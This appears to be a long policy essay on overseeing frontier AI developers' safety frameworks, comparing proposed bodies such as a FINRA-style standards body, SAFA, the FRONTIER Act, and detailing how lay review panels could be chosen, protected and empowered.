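Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body on July 14, 2026. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had been shown to work, they would have to go through it to deploy a model in the United States.

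Hassabis based his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The body would review AI models, not safety frameworks, so how much it could do about framework changes would depend partly on how closely it followed FINRA.

#### How FINRA works

A firm that buys and sells shares for the public in the United States generally has to join FINRA, which its member firms fund through fees. FINRA writes rules of conduct, inspects firms' records, and can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules. An industry that funds its own regulator has an incentive to go easy on itself, and FINRA's structure includes two protections against this.

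The first is FINRA's board, on which public governors must outnumber industry representatives. A public governor is someone without significant business ties to the brokerage industry, so finance professors, former regulators and executives from other industries can qualify. FINRA's public governors are therefore public-interest members, and few of them resemble the small investors FINRA is meant to protect. Nguyen and colleagues also mention a worry about "composition drift", in which public governors gradually acquire conflicts of interest that pull the board away from the public's priorities.

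The other protection is a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The most important changes cannot take effect until the SEC approves them. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide but can take up to 240 on a disputed change. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

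If a similar system covered AI safety frameworks, a developer that wanted to loosen a safeguard would have to publish a draft, hear objections and wait for an answer. But brokers do not go through this process when they change their own internal procedures. They usually only have to make sure that the new procedures still satisfy FINRA's rules. A safety framework is closer to a broker's internal procedures than to FINRA's rulebook, so a body modeled closely on FINRA would set a minimum standard and let each developer amend its framework freely above it. To review individual framework changes, the new body would need a power that FINRA does not normally use over its members.

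#### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Soon after Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. The White House told the companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved.

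OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no sign of a launch by early December.

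According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, set guidelines for reporting safety incidents, and decide what qualifications auditors need. The companies were still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. Some of those involved think the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing office, has too few resources to test models thoroughly.

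Reports of the plan mention no seats for the public. For chief executive, the companies considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, a venture capitalist. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's foundation. Several could serve as public-interest members, but none is a lay person in any useful sense.

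One of SAFA's planned tasks, defining how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice, could still matter a great deal for framework changes because it could cover how a developer may withdraw a commitment. SAFA could require its members to publish a draft of every material change, say what it would weaken, and wait for a panel that included lay members to respond. A shared rule would also partly answer Anthropic's argument against restraining itself alone, because if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had to give the same notice, none of them would lose ground to the other two by giving it.

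Other competitors might not join. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products' safety. Elon Musk has suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models, which would involve plenty of experts but no one from outside the industry.

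#### Objections to self-regulation

Austin argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC supervises it, and that SAFA would have no equivalent. The lack of a supervisor also affects what SAFA could enforce. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the court doubted that a private organisation could lawfully use so much power unsupervised. SAFA could avoid that problem by relying on contracts with its members, but a member that disliked a ruling might then leave. Reports of the plan do not say what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

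Competition law is another obstacle. If three competitors agreed not to loosen a safeguard or speed up a release without a joint panel's approval, they could appear to be illegally restricting competition. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that companies could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He warned that the leading companies could appear to be entrenching their position.

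The accord that President Trump signed with the companies in September appears to allow regular meetings to set safety standards. Austin reads this as a permission that the administration could withdraw. Shortly before the accord, Trump had threatened the companies with the government's criminal and regulatory powers if they tried to slow AI development. A panel that approved looser safeguards would probably have little to fear from the administration, but the administration might withdraw the permission if a panel told a company to wait.

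Nguyen and colleagues support the FINRA idea but want stronger protection from the influence of the companies that pay for it. They compare industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate their bonds, an arrangement that undermined trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. Under their plan, no money from an AI company would influence the standards. Industry could pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would do the evaluations. Companies would also have to sign multi-year agreements that tie their funding to access, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

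They also want the body to reserve seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments, and to protect funding for assessments of effects on rights such as privacy. This is the clearest call for public-interest seats in the debate over an industry body. But the seats would go to organisations, whose delegates are usually professionals, and are meant to make test results more widely trusted. As it stands, the proposal would not give those delegates a say over changes to a company's framework.

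Choosing the organisations would also be awkward. In November a group of critics published a statement that called Anthropic unsafe and accused it of weakening its safety pledges. Hashim and colleagues report that one signatory, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, said numerous safety groups privately agreed but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding. This is one critic's account of private conversations, but if it is even partly right, an AI safety group given a seat would not necessarily be independent, and a consumer association or a church might feel freer to object.

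### Bodies that governments create or support

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters would have to introduce it again.

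The July bill would make large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for its contents. The biggest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, a private body that assesses whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. This duty would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

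The verifier would have a right of access to unredacted records and to the company's staff and systems. It would report at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would publish a version without sensitive details. Refusing access could cost the company up to $1 million a day.

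This would be a big improvement on voluntary arrangements for overseeing frameworks. The verifier would examine whether the company had followed the rules and whether the rules were good enough, and could recommend changes. The bill contains no specific penalty for rejecting a recommendation, although the Commerce Department could issue regulations that make some corrections compulsory.

The bill is much weaker on framework changes. A developer could make a material change at once and would then have 30 days to publish a justification, as in California. The verifier might not report on the new version for another six months. It would have to report sooner if it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, but by then the company could already have released a model under the weaker rule.

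The July text creates no lay or consumer seats. Its only advisory bodies are expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, which would help the Commerce Department decide which verifiers to license. The department would have to consult the public on its regulations, including the minimum requirements for frameworks and the criteria for deciding which changes are material. The public would have no part in deciding whether a particular company's change met those rules.

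That omission is important because the verifiers would have to make a value judgement. Under the bill, a company's protections are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill does not tell verifiers to consider who benefits and who bears the danger, so a model whose medical benefits narrowly outweighed the expected deaths from attacks might well pass even if the people at risk gained nothing from it. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article in favour of an earlier draft, explained that CAISI would define acceptable risk together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. This would take the decision away from the company but give the public no part in it.

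Supporters prefer licensed private verifiers to a conventional regulator because they expect the verifiers to adapt faster. In June, the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) described private organisations as inherently more agile. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licences if those methods failed.

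Competition could also have the opposite effect, because developers hire their own verifiers and might look for lenient ones, much as bond issuers once did with rating agencies. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence, but it would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had been guilty of wilful misconduct. It is also unclear who would supervise them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill does little to set up the office on which everything else depends, and the July text indeed establishes the official in charge only in its list of definitions.

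Two fairly small amendments would make the bill a basis for lay review. One would require developers to publish material changes before they take effect, rather than up to 30 days afterward. The other would add a panel with lay members alongside the expert panels and ask it to consider those changes. The panel could start from the verifier's assessment, so it would not have to investigate the company on its own.

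#### Later bills

Trahan released a revised version of the FRONTIER Act in November. Since July, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have also published a draft SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff has introduced a MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, as it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

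A licensing system would give a reviewing body much more leverage, because the regulator could refuse to license a model if the developer had weakened its framework without a public review. None of the three bills was written mainly to provide such a review, so legislators would still have to decide who should conduct it and whether lay people should take part.

The later bills also leave states more room to regulate. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers related to outside assessment of their frameworks, which would probably have ruled out a state panel of lay reviewers. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

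It may be some time before any of them passes. Democrats will control Congress from January and might get help from some Republicans, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects such measures to be difficult to pass, partly because President Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry. His administration can act more quickly. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Because the president can order this without legislation, he can also drop it without Congress. Austin notes that Ferguson sits on the force while his agency investigates several of the companies.

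#### California and Australia

California could act faster than Congress. On November 18 it published a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that called for independent monitors at AI laboratories and emergency shutdown orders. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. The state also runs Engaged California, a programme to collect residents' views on policy. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists it with other efforts to consult the public on AI, such as a civic assembly in Snohomish and citizens' panels in Utah. California has some experience of public deliberation and may soon have much stronger powers over developers, but it would have to link that deliberation to the use of those powers.

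The Australian government announced on November 10 that it would legislate for a new regulator of advanced AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that companies would have to publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, and would face significant penalties for breaking the rules. The government has not yet settled most of the details and plans to consult on them. Lay seats would be easier to add now than after the regulator opens.

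#### A randomly chosen council

Unlike the federal bills, Frazier's proposal starts with the public. It would create a council of 100 randomly chosen people and tie it to federal procurement. The government is an important customer for AI companies and can attach conditions to its contracts. Presidents have done this before, for example to raise the minimum wage that federal contractors pay.

The contracts could require a company to send the council every material change to its framework, provide the evidence behind it, and wait for an answer before putting it into effect. This could be quicker than passing a law that covered the whole industry. It would also give the council power that citizens' assemblies usually lack, since a company that ignored the council could lose business.

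This arrangement has serious weaknesses. A company could give up its government contracts if the conditions became too expensive, and the arrangement would not cover a developer that sold nothing to the government. An administration that wanted faster development could remove the condition or decline to enforce it. The government might also be reluctant to cancel a contract for a model that its own agencies relied on, even if the council strongly objected to the company's new framework. A statute could address several of these problems by making the council permanent and extending its review to every large developer, but it would face the same delays in Congress as the other bills.

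## How members would be chosen, trained and protected

Frazier's council would fill its seats by lottery, but most proposals for overseeing AI developers give little detail on who would pick lay members, how they would vote or who could dismiss them. Lay members are unlikely to change much if the company can replace them, the experts can always outvote them, or they have no staff to check claims. Several existing bodies, mainly British regulators and international organisations, have written rules on these points that an AI oversight body could adapt.

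### Who appoints the members

| Method | Independence from the developer | Resemblance to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Company appointment | Weak | Up to the company, which tends to choose prominent people |
| Appointment by existing members | Good, once members the company chose have left | Poor, if members choose people like themselves |
| Nomination by civil society | Good, if the groups take no industry money | Covers only people who have an organisation |
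| Public appointment | Good, but the government gains influence | Favours people with distinguished careers |
| Sortition | Good, because nobody picks the winners | Good on a large panel, unreliable on a small one |

Ethics boards whose members are appointed by the company have a poor record. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes an advisory council that Google closed a week after announcing it, partly because employees petitioned over two of the members it had chosen. Axon, which makes tasers, had an ethics board for three years. Nine of the eleven members resigned in 2022, after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Schuett and colleagues think a separate committee should often choose the first members, who would then choose their successors.

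Letting members elect their own successors would protect a board from the company in later years, but it would not guarantee lay representation. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect their own successors, and none is a lay member. Meta's Oversight Board at least lets the public suggest candidates through an online portal.

The bylaws of the Global Fund (2016), which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, let outside groups fill seats on its board. Charities from rich countries have one seat, charities from poor countries have another, and a third goes to someone who has HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. Each group decides how to select its own representative, so the Fund's managers cannot pick a patient who is unlikely to challenge them. This would be harder to do for AI, because the future victims of an AI-assisted epidemic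 have no organisations to nominate someone, as people with HIV do. The seats would probably go to consumer groups, unions or AI safety charities.

Officials who make the final choice of members can also delay such a body. The European Commission appoints the members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which is meant to include civil society. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, campaigners objected to how slowly and secretively the forum was being set up.

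British ministers appoint the members of two regulators that must include many lay people. The Legal Services Board (LSB) supervises the bodies that regulate lawyers in England and Wales, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and embryo research. Ministerial appointment prevents a profession from filling the board with its own people, but it favours candidates with impressive careers. For example, the LSB's interim chair, Catherine Brown, counts as lay and used to run the Food Standards Agency, according to the LSB's *About the Board*.

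A government that wanted faster AI development could also appoint people who agreed with it. Splitting the appointments among several bodies would make this harder. The British government appoints most members of the UK's Human Tissue Authority, but the Welsh and Northern Irish authorities appoint one each. In the United States, the two parties' leaders in Congress and a group of state attorneys general could each fill some of the seats.

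Whoever appoints the members needs a definition of "lay". The *Legal Services Act 2007* excludes anyone who has ever been a solicitor, a barrister or another kind of authorised lawyer, so a law professor who never qualified could hold a lay seat. AI has no licensed profession, so a similar test would exclude almost nobody. A better test would exclude people who have worked in AI research, taken money from a developer or held a significant stake in one.

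### Lotteries and the size of a panel

A lottery stops anyone from picking sympathetic members, but it can easily leave whole groups off a small body. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of 12 has about a 28% chance (0.9 to the power 12) of including no one from that group. For a panel of 100, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. A country has many such groups, and if there were five separate groups of 10% each, a random panel of 12 would miss at least one of them about 85% of the time.

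In practice, a lottery can select only from people who agree to take part, and some groups agree much more often than others (*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, 2024). If a third of the population had degrees and graduates were twice as likely as others to accept an invitation, half of the volunteers would be graduates.

Organisers correct for this with a stratified lottery. They invite a large random sample, collect details about the people who volunteer, and set quotas for the final panel. In an example from *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), a panel of 100 must have exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree. Repeatedly drawing 100 volunteers at random until a panel met every quota would be fair, but it would take far too long because a medium-sized assembly typically has 20 to 30 quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz designed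 an algorithm that gives every valid panel the same chance without working through the failed draws, and it could handle 78 of the 86 real lotteries they tried.

A quota of at least one seat would remove the 28% risk for the group in the example, but a small panel soon runs out of seats. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) notes that a panel can have the right numbers of women and young people but too few young women. Setting quotas for combinations of traits solves this only up to a point, because the number of combinations grows exponentially, according to *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024). Two sexes, three age bands and two levels of education make 12 combinations, which would fill a 12-seat panel without accounting for region or ethnicity.

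Quotas can also correct only for characteristics the organisers ask about. People who volunteer to discuss AI may be unusually worried or enthusiastic about it, so the invitation should ask about their attitude. The organisers should also check the answers, because volunteers from groups with few volunteers have a better chance of selection, which gives others a reason to lie about belonging to those groups.

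Members who leave can upset this balance. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) reports that it is common for some members to drop out on or around the first day. A standing body would have to keep its members for years, so it should choose substitutes in the same lottery.

A small standing body could therefore work well alongside a larger panel that meets occasionally. In 2019, the German-speaking community of Belgium created the first permanent government chamber chosen by lot, a council of 24 citizens that sets topics for larger assemblies. For AI, a panel of 100 could meet every year or two to discuss how much remaining risk people should have to accept, and in return for which benefits. A standing body of about 11 would then apply the panel's answers to each framework change. Frazier's council of 100 is a good size for the panel, but would be too large to review a company that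 amends its framework every two months. A second lottery among former panel members could fill the lay seats on the standing body with people who already knew the subject and had shown they would attend.

### Lay majorities, chairs and votes

American research ethics boards need only one non-scientist, but some British regulators must have far more lay members. The Legal Services Board and each of its committees must have a lay majority. Under the 2004 law that set up the Human Tissue Authority, at least half of the authority's members must never have had a professional interest in the activities it regulates.

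The HFEA is the closest to an AI body because its work is both technical and morally disputed. The rules headed *The Authority* in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act bar doctors, and people who have worked with embryos or funded research on them, from being chair or deputy chair. These professionals must make up at least a third of the other members but fewer than half. If there were ten other members, exactly four would have to be professionals, so outsiders would hold eight of the twelve seats. The minimum for professionals is also useful because it stops a minister from filling the authority with people who cannot follow the evidence.

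None of this proves that lay majorities or lay chairs lead to better decisions. In 2014 the LSB decided to require all new chairs of the largest legal regulators to be lay people (Manchester Law Society, *Lay chairs mandated by the LSB for regulatory bodies*, 2014). Critics said the LSB lacked evidence for the requirement. The LSB replied that direct evidence was very unlikely to exist, because nobody could observe what a regulator would have decided under a different chair (Legal Futures, *LSB to impose controversial lay chair requirement on regulators*).

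According to Legal Futures' *LSB and Law Society on new collision course over SRA appointments*, the solicitors' regulator argued that the real threat to its independence was that the Law Society ran its board appointments on behalf of the profession. The Law Society later lost control of those appointments. An AI body should probably have both a lay chair and an appointments process that developers don't control. Studies of ethics boards found that the chair and the main reviewer do much of the talking, so a lay chair would at least put an outsider in a role where the others have to listen, though this would help little if the developer chose the chair.

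The voting rule can matter as much as the number of seats. Suppose a body has six lay members and five experts, and a developer asks it to approve a weaker safeguard. Under a simple majority rule, any six members can approve the change. If the body requires a majority of each group, approval takes at least four lay votes and three expert votes.

| Votes for the change | Simple majority | Majority in each group |
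|---|---|---|
| 5 experts, 1 lay member | Passes | Fails |
| No experts, 6 lay members | Passes | Fails |
| 5 experts, 3 lay members | Passes | Fails, because the lay members are tied |
| 3 experts, 4 lay members | Passes | Passes |

Under a simple majority, the experts can win by persuading one lay member, and the lay members can ignore a unanimous warning from the experts. Requiring a majority of each group prevents both, but it also lets three people block a change that the other eight support. That seems acceptable when a company wants to loosen a safeguard, because the existing protection stays in place. But three people should not be able to stop a company from tightening one, so the body should require both majorities only for changes that increase risk.

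The Global Fund has used a stricter version of this rule for years. Its 20 voting members form two groups of ten, one of donors, business and private foundations, and the other of developing countries, charities and affected communities. A motion needs two-thirds of those present in each group, so when everyone attends, any four members of a group can block it. The Fund also makes it easier to refuse money than to commit it. When the board decides without a vote, four objections from either group block a proposal to fund something, but blocking a proposal not to fund it takes four objections from each group. An AI body could similarly make it easier to keep a safeguard than to remove it.

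Attendance rules need the same care. If any six members of the 11-member body could hold a meeting, five experts and one lay member could decide for everyone. The Global Fund prevents this by requiring a majority of each group to be present. The LSB and the HFEA can make valid decisions while seats are vacant, which keeps them working but puts less pressure on ministers to fill lay seats promptly. If an AI body could not approve looser safeguards without enough lay members, the developer would have a good reason to want those seats filled.

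Dividing the votes does not guarantee that each group will vote as outsiders expect. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives environmental, social and economic members a third of the votes each, according to FSC's *Governance*. At a meeting in Bali, its members considered a motion to certify plantations that had replaced native forest between 1994 and 2020. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* reports that the motion won large majorities in all three groups, and that many environmental organisations were keener on it than business members were.

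### Training and technical staff

Lay members need to learn enough to question an estimate without taking on all the assumptions of whoever teaches them. The residents who reviewed DNA research in Cambridge studied for about a hundred hours and heard scientists argue both sides. HFEA members work three days a month, so they would need more than four months to put in as many hours. New members of an AI body should therefore start before their predecessors leave. The LSB has a board apprentice alongside its eight members, and an AI body could similarly let future members attend for several months without a vote.

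Past framework changes would make good training material. For example, members could read Anthropic's 2025 footnote on theft by insiders, the company's reasons for it and a critic's reply, then practise deciding whether to approve the change. The developer should explain its own systems but should not run the course.

Lay members could also prepare for each meeting together. According to GFAN (2025), a network of campaigners for the Global Fund, the three delegations that represent communities and charities meet before board meetings to agree on their most important points. A lay member who has discussed an objection with five colleagues may find it easier to raise in front of the experts.

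Members also need staff who can check a developer's calculations. The Legal Services Board appoints its own chief executive and staff, who are not civil servants. It has about 48 employees and a budget of more than £5.8 million, according to a recruitment notice. At the Global Fund, an inspector general checks how the organisation manages its main risks and reports directly to the board, so managers cannot tone down the findings first.

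The staff of an AI body should answer to all its members, and any three members should be able to order an analysis. Otherwise a chair could quietly keep the lay members from getting the evidence they wanted. The staff will sometimes need a specialist, for example in virology. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) lets American ethics boards invite specialists but doesn't let those specialists vote, which adds knowledge without changing the balance between lay members and experts.

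### Pay, terms and conflicts of interest

The UK government (2024) advertised three lay seats on the HFEA at £7,883 a year for three days' work a month, or about £219 a day. That might suit a retired professional, but someone who would lose wages or have to pay for childcare could struggle to accept it. Low pay can therefore undo some of what a stratified lottery achieves. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries for part-time work, which solves that problem but could make them afraid of losing their seats.

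The fear of losing a well-paid seat matters less if nobody can offer to renew it. LSB members can serve up to five years, and the minister can reappoint them once. HFEA members are appointed for up to three years, and ministers can renew their appointments. A member of either body who hopes for another term has a reason not to annoy the government. The Oversight Board largely avoids this problem by automatically renewing members who have done the work their contracts require.

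Very short terms leave members little time to build up experience. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out that OpenAI created this problem by changing the membership of its internal Safety Advisory Group every year. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, so no single president can easily replace them all. Fourteen years would be too long for a lay member, who would gradually become an insider. A single term of four or five years, with a few seats changing each year, would give members time to learn and no reason to seek anyone's favour.

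Conflict-of-interest rules also have to cover events after the appointment. A lay member of the Legal Services Board who becomes a lawyer loses the seat immediately. A member of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority with an interest in a licence must disclose it and normally take no further part. If the member takes part anyway, the decision is void, which gives the other members a strong reason to ask about their colleagues' interests. American ethics boards also exclude a member with a conflicting interest, but can still ask that person for information.

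For AI, a ban on all financial interests would go too far, because many people's pension funds own shares in Alphabet. The rule could instead prohibit direct holdings in developers and require members to disclose money that their employer or charity receives from one. It should also bar members from working for a developer for a few years after they leave, because a member who expects a job offer could be as compliant as one who owns shares.

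### Dismissal, lawsuits and money

Members need protection from dismissal over an unwelcome vote. The minister can remove an LSB member only for specified reasons, such as six months of neglecting the work, a criminal conviction or bankruptcy, and must first consult the country's most senior judge. One of the reasons is being "otherwise unfit", which a determined minister could interpret broadly.

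The Oversight Board's rule against removing members over their rulings is weak because the same people, all chosen by Meta, give both of the approvals needed for a removal. The managers of the company that employs the Board's staff need the trustees' consent to remove a member, but the bylaws automatically make each individual trustee a manager. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* warned early on that Meta and the trustees could use their power over budgets, appointments and removals to influence the Board. An AI oversight body could let members appeal against removal to a judge or an arbitrator whom the AI developer did not choose.

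Courts might not uphold protection from dismissal for members of an American federal body. Caputo observed that the courts have been turning against agencies independent of the president, at least since the Supreme Court's *Seila Law* decision in 2020. A body created by contract would avoid that problem, but its members' protection would depend on how firmly the contract bound the developer.

Members also need protection from lawsuits. Delaying a new model could cost a developer a great deal of money, and even an unsuccessful claim could ruin an ordinary person. LSB members and staff are not liable for damages for their official work unless they acted in bad faith or breached human rights law. A non-statutory body could get much of this protection from the developer's promise not to sue and from insurance, which would also have to cover claims by shareholders or customers.

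The developer should not be able to cut off funding either. Just Security noted in 2026 that Meta was still the only contributor to the Oversight Board's trust. Caputo suggests giving internal safety teams a separate fund that does not depend on the company's growth, much as the Federal Reserve funds itself with interest from government securities instead of money from Congress.

An AI body could have a permanent endowment. If it cost as much to run as the LSB and spent 4% of its endowment a year, it would need about £145 million, which a leading developer could afford. Technical AI staff would probably cost more than the LSB's employees, so the endowment might need to be several times larger. Legislators could instead impose a levy on all large developers, as Parliament did on the legal profession to pay for the LSB. This would prevent any one company from withdrawing its funding, but legislators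 could still reduce the levy.

### Members from other countries

An epidemic started with an American model's help could kill people anywhere, but most of the bodies that might review the model would draw their members from the United States. Allocating 11 seats by world population would be impractical. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so they would get roughly half a seat, and Congress would be very unlikely to give such a body legal powers over American companies.

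International organisations usually reserve seats for regions instead. The Oversight Board must have members from seven regions and has six months to restore the balance if one is no longer represented. Developing countries hold seven of the Global Fund's 20 votes, one for each World Health Organization region and an extra one for Africa. The Forest Stewardship Council splits the votes in each chamber equally between members from the global North and South, so wealthy countries cannot outvote poorer ones by having more members.

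These rules ensure that members come from a range of countries, but they don't make members typical of the people in those countries. Nguyen and colleagues' plan to reserve seats for allied governments would also leave out most of the world's poorer countries.

An American AI body could reserve two or three of its lay seats for people from abroad, although security rules might keep them from seeing some of the evidence. It could reach many more people by holding occasional panels in several countries and giving each the same question and briefing. Stanford and Meta's forum on chatbots, which ran in four countries, suggests that this is practical. If the body approved a risk that a panel in India or Brazil had rejected, it would have to explain why publicly. People in countries whose governments would not allow an independent lottery would face the same risk but have no panel.

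## What the body could decide, and by what test

A company can ignore even a well-chosen and well-protected body if it can only give advice. But a body that could block every framework change might hold a company to rules that no longer make sense. The body's power should depend on the kind of change, and its members need a clear test for using that power.

### From advice to veto

| Power | What the company must do | If the company refuses | What could make the power enforceable |
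|---|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | Show the body a draft and hear its views before the vote | The body can protest, perhaps only in private | A charter clause that makes an amendment invalid without consultation |
| Publishing an opinion | Let the body say publicly what it thinks | The body reports that the company shut it out | A contract against censorship, and a trust deed that protects the body's money |
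| Requiring a reasoned reply | Answer each objection in public | The company pays a fine, or the change does not take effect | A contract or a statute |
| Delaying a change | Follow the old rule for a fixed period | A court orders it to, or a regulator suspends its licence | A charter, a licence or a statute |
| Sending a change back | Revise or defend the change, then vote on it again | The amendment has no effect | A charter or a statute |
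| Veto | Keep the old rule unless the body agrees | A court sets the amendment aside, or the company loses its licence | A charter, an agreement with a shareholder, a licence or a statute |

Anthropic's LTBT has only the weakest of these powers, consultation, over changes to the company's policy. Consultation can help when directors are undecided, but they can overrule private advice without facing public criticism. Publishing the advice exposes them to that criticism. A duty to reply adds a little more pressure, because a company that has to answer an objection in writing may find it has no good answer.

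These modest powers can achieve something, as Meta's Oversight Board did with about a third of its recommendations. But Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on military uses of AI research, that ethics reviews without the power to stop anything can do harm, because an organisation can treat the paperwork as a substitute for changing its decision. Meta's record suggests that this is too strong as a general rule, but it is a fair warning about the changes a company most wants to make, where a reviewing body matters most.

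The power to delay a change is the weakest power that keeps a protection in place. During the delay, the company has to follow the old rule, and employees, customers and legislators have time to react. The British House of Lords can similarly hold up most bills for about a year but cannot stop them.

The body could send a change back to the company's board with its objections, and the board would have to address them and vote again. The second vote could require a larger majority. If Anthropic required two-thirds of its seven directors, five would have to agree, so the three whom the founders choose would have to persuade at least two of the others.

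Even a veto over changes to the framework would not stop the company from breaking the framework as written. A veto is therefore worth little unless someone can also enforce the framework. The charter or licence that creates the veto should also forbid the company to release a model in breach of the existing rules.

Each legal form also has a weakness. A contract lets the body sue, but it would have little claim to damages if it has lost no money, so the contract should entitle it to a court order. A trust deed binds the trustees but not the company. The LTBT's deed could require the trustees to remove directors who ignored a veto, but the trustees could not dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

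### What directors can sign away

Company law limits how much power a board can hand over. Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages a company's business unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors also owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide.

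Consultation, replies, delay and reconsideration fit these rules fairly easily because the board still makes the final decision. A veto takes that decision away from the board, so it matters a great deal which document contains the veto.

Just before it went public, the investment bank Moelis signed an agreement that required its founder's consent for 18 kinds of corporate action. A stockholder challenged the agreement nearly nine years later, and in 2024 the judge, J. Travis Laster, struck down the consent rights, writing that when market practice conflicts with the law, "the statute prevails". Delaware's Supreme Court reversed him in January 2026, but only because the challenge had come too late, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that the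 court did not decide whether such rights go too far, and that stockholders can still challenge how a company uses them in a particular case.

In 2024, Delaware's legislature made agreements like this easier by letting a company sign contracts with its stockholders that restrict its actions or require someone's approval for them, as long as its charter could lawfully contain the same terms (Law360's *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into Dexit Debate* describes the change). A review panel would not normally be a stockholder. If the company hired the panel as an agent instead, the Delaware Code would still subject the arrangement to the rule that the board manages the company. The company could solve this by giving the panel a single share with no right to profits, like the LTBT's.

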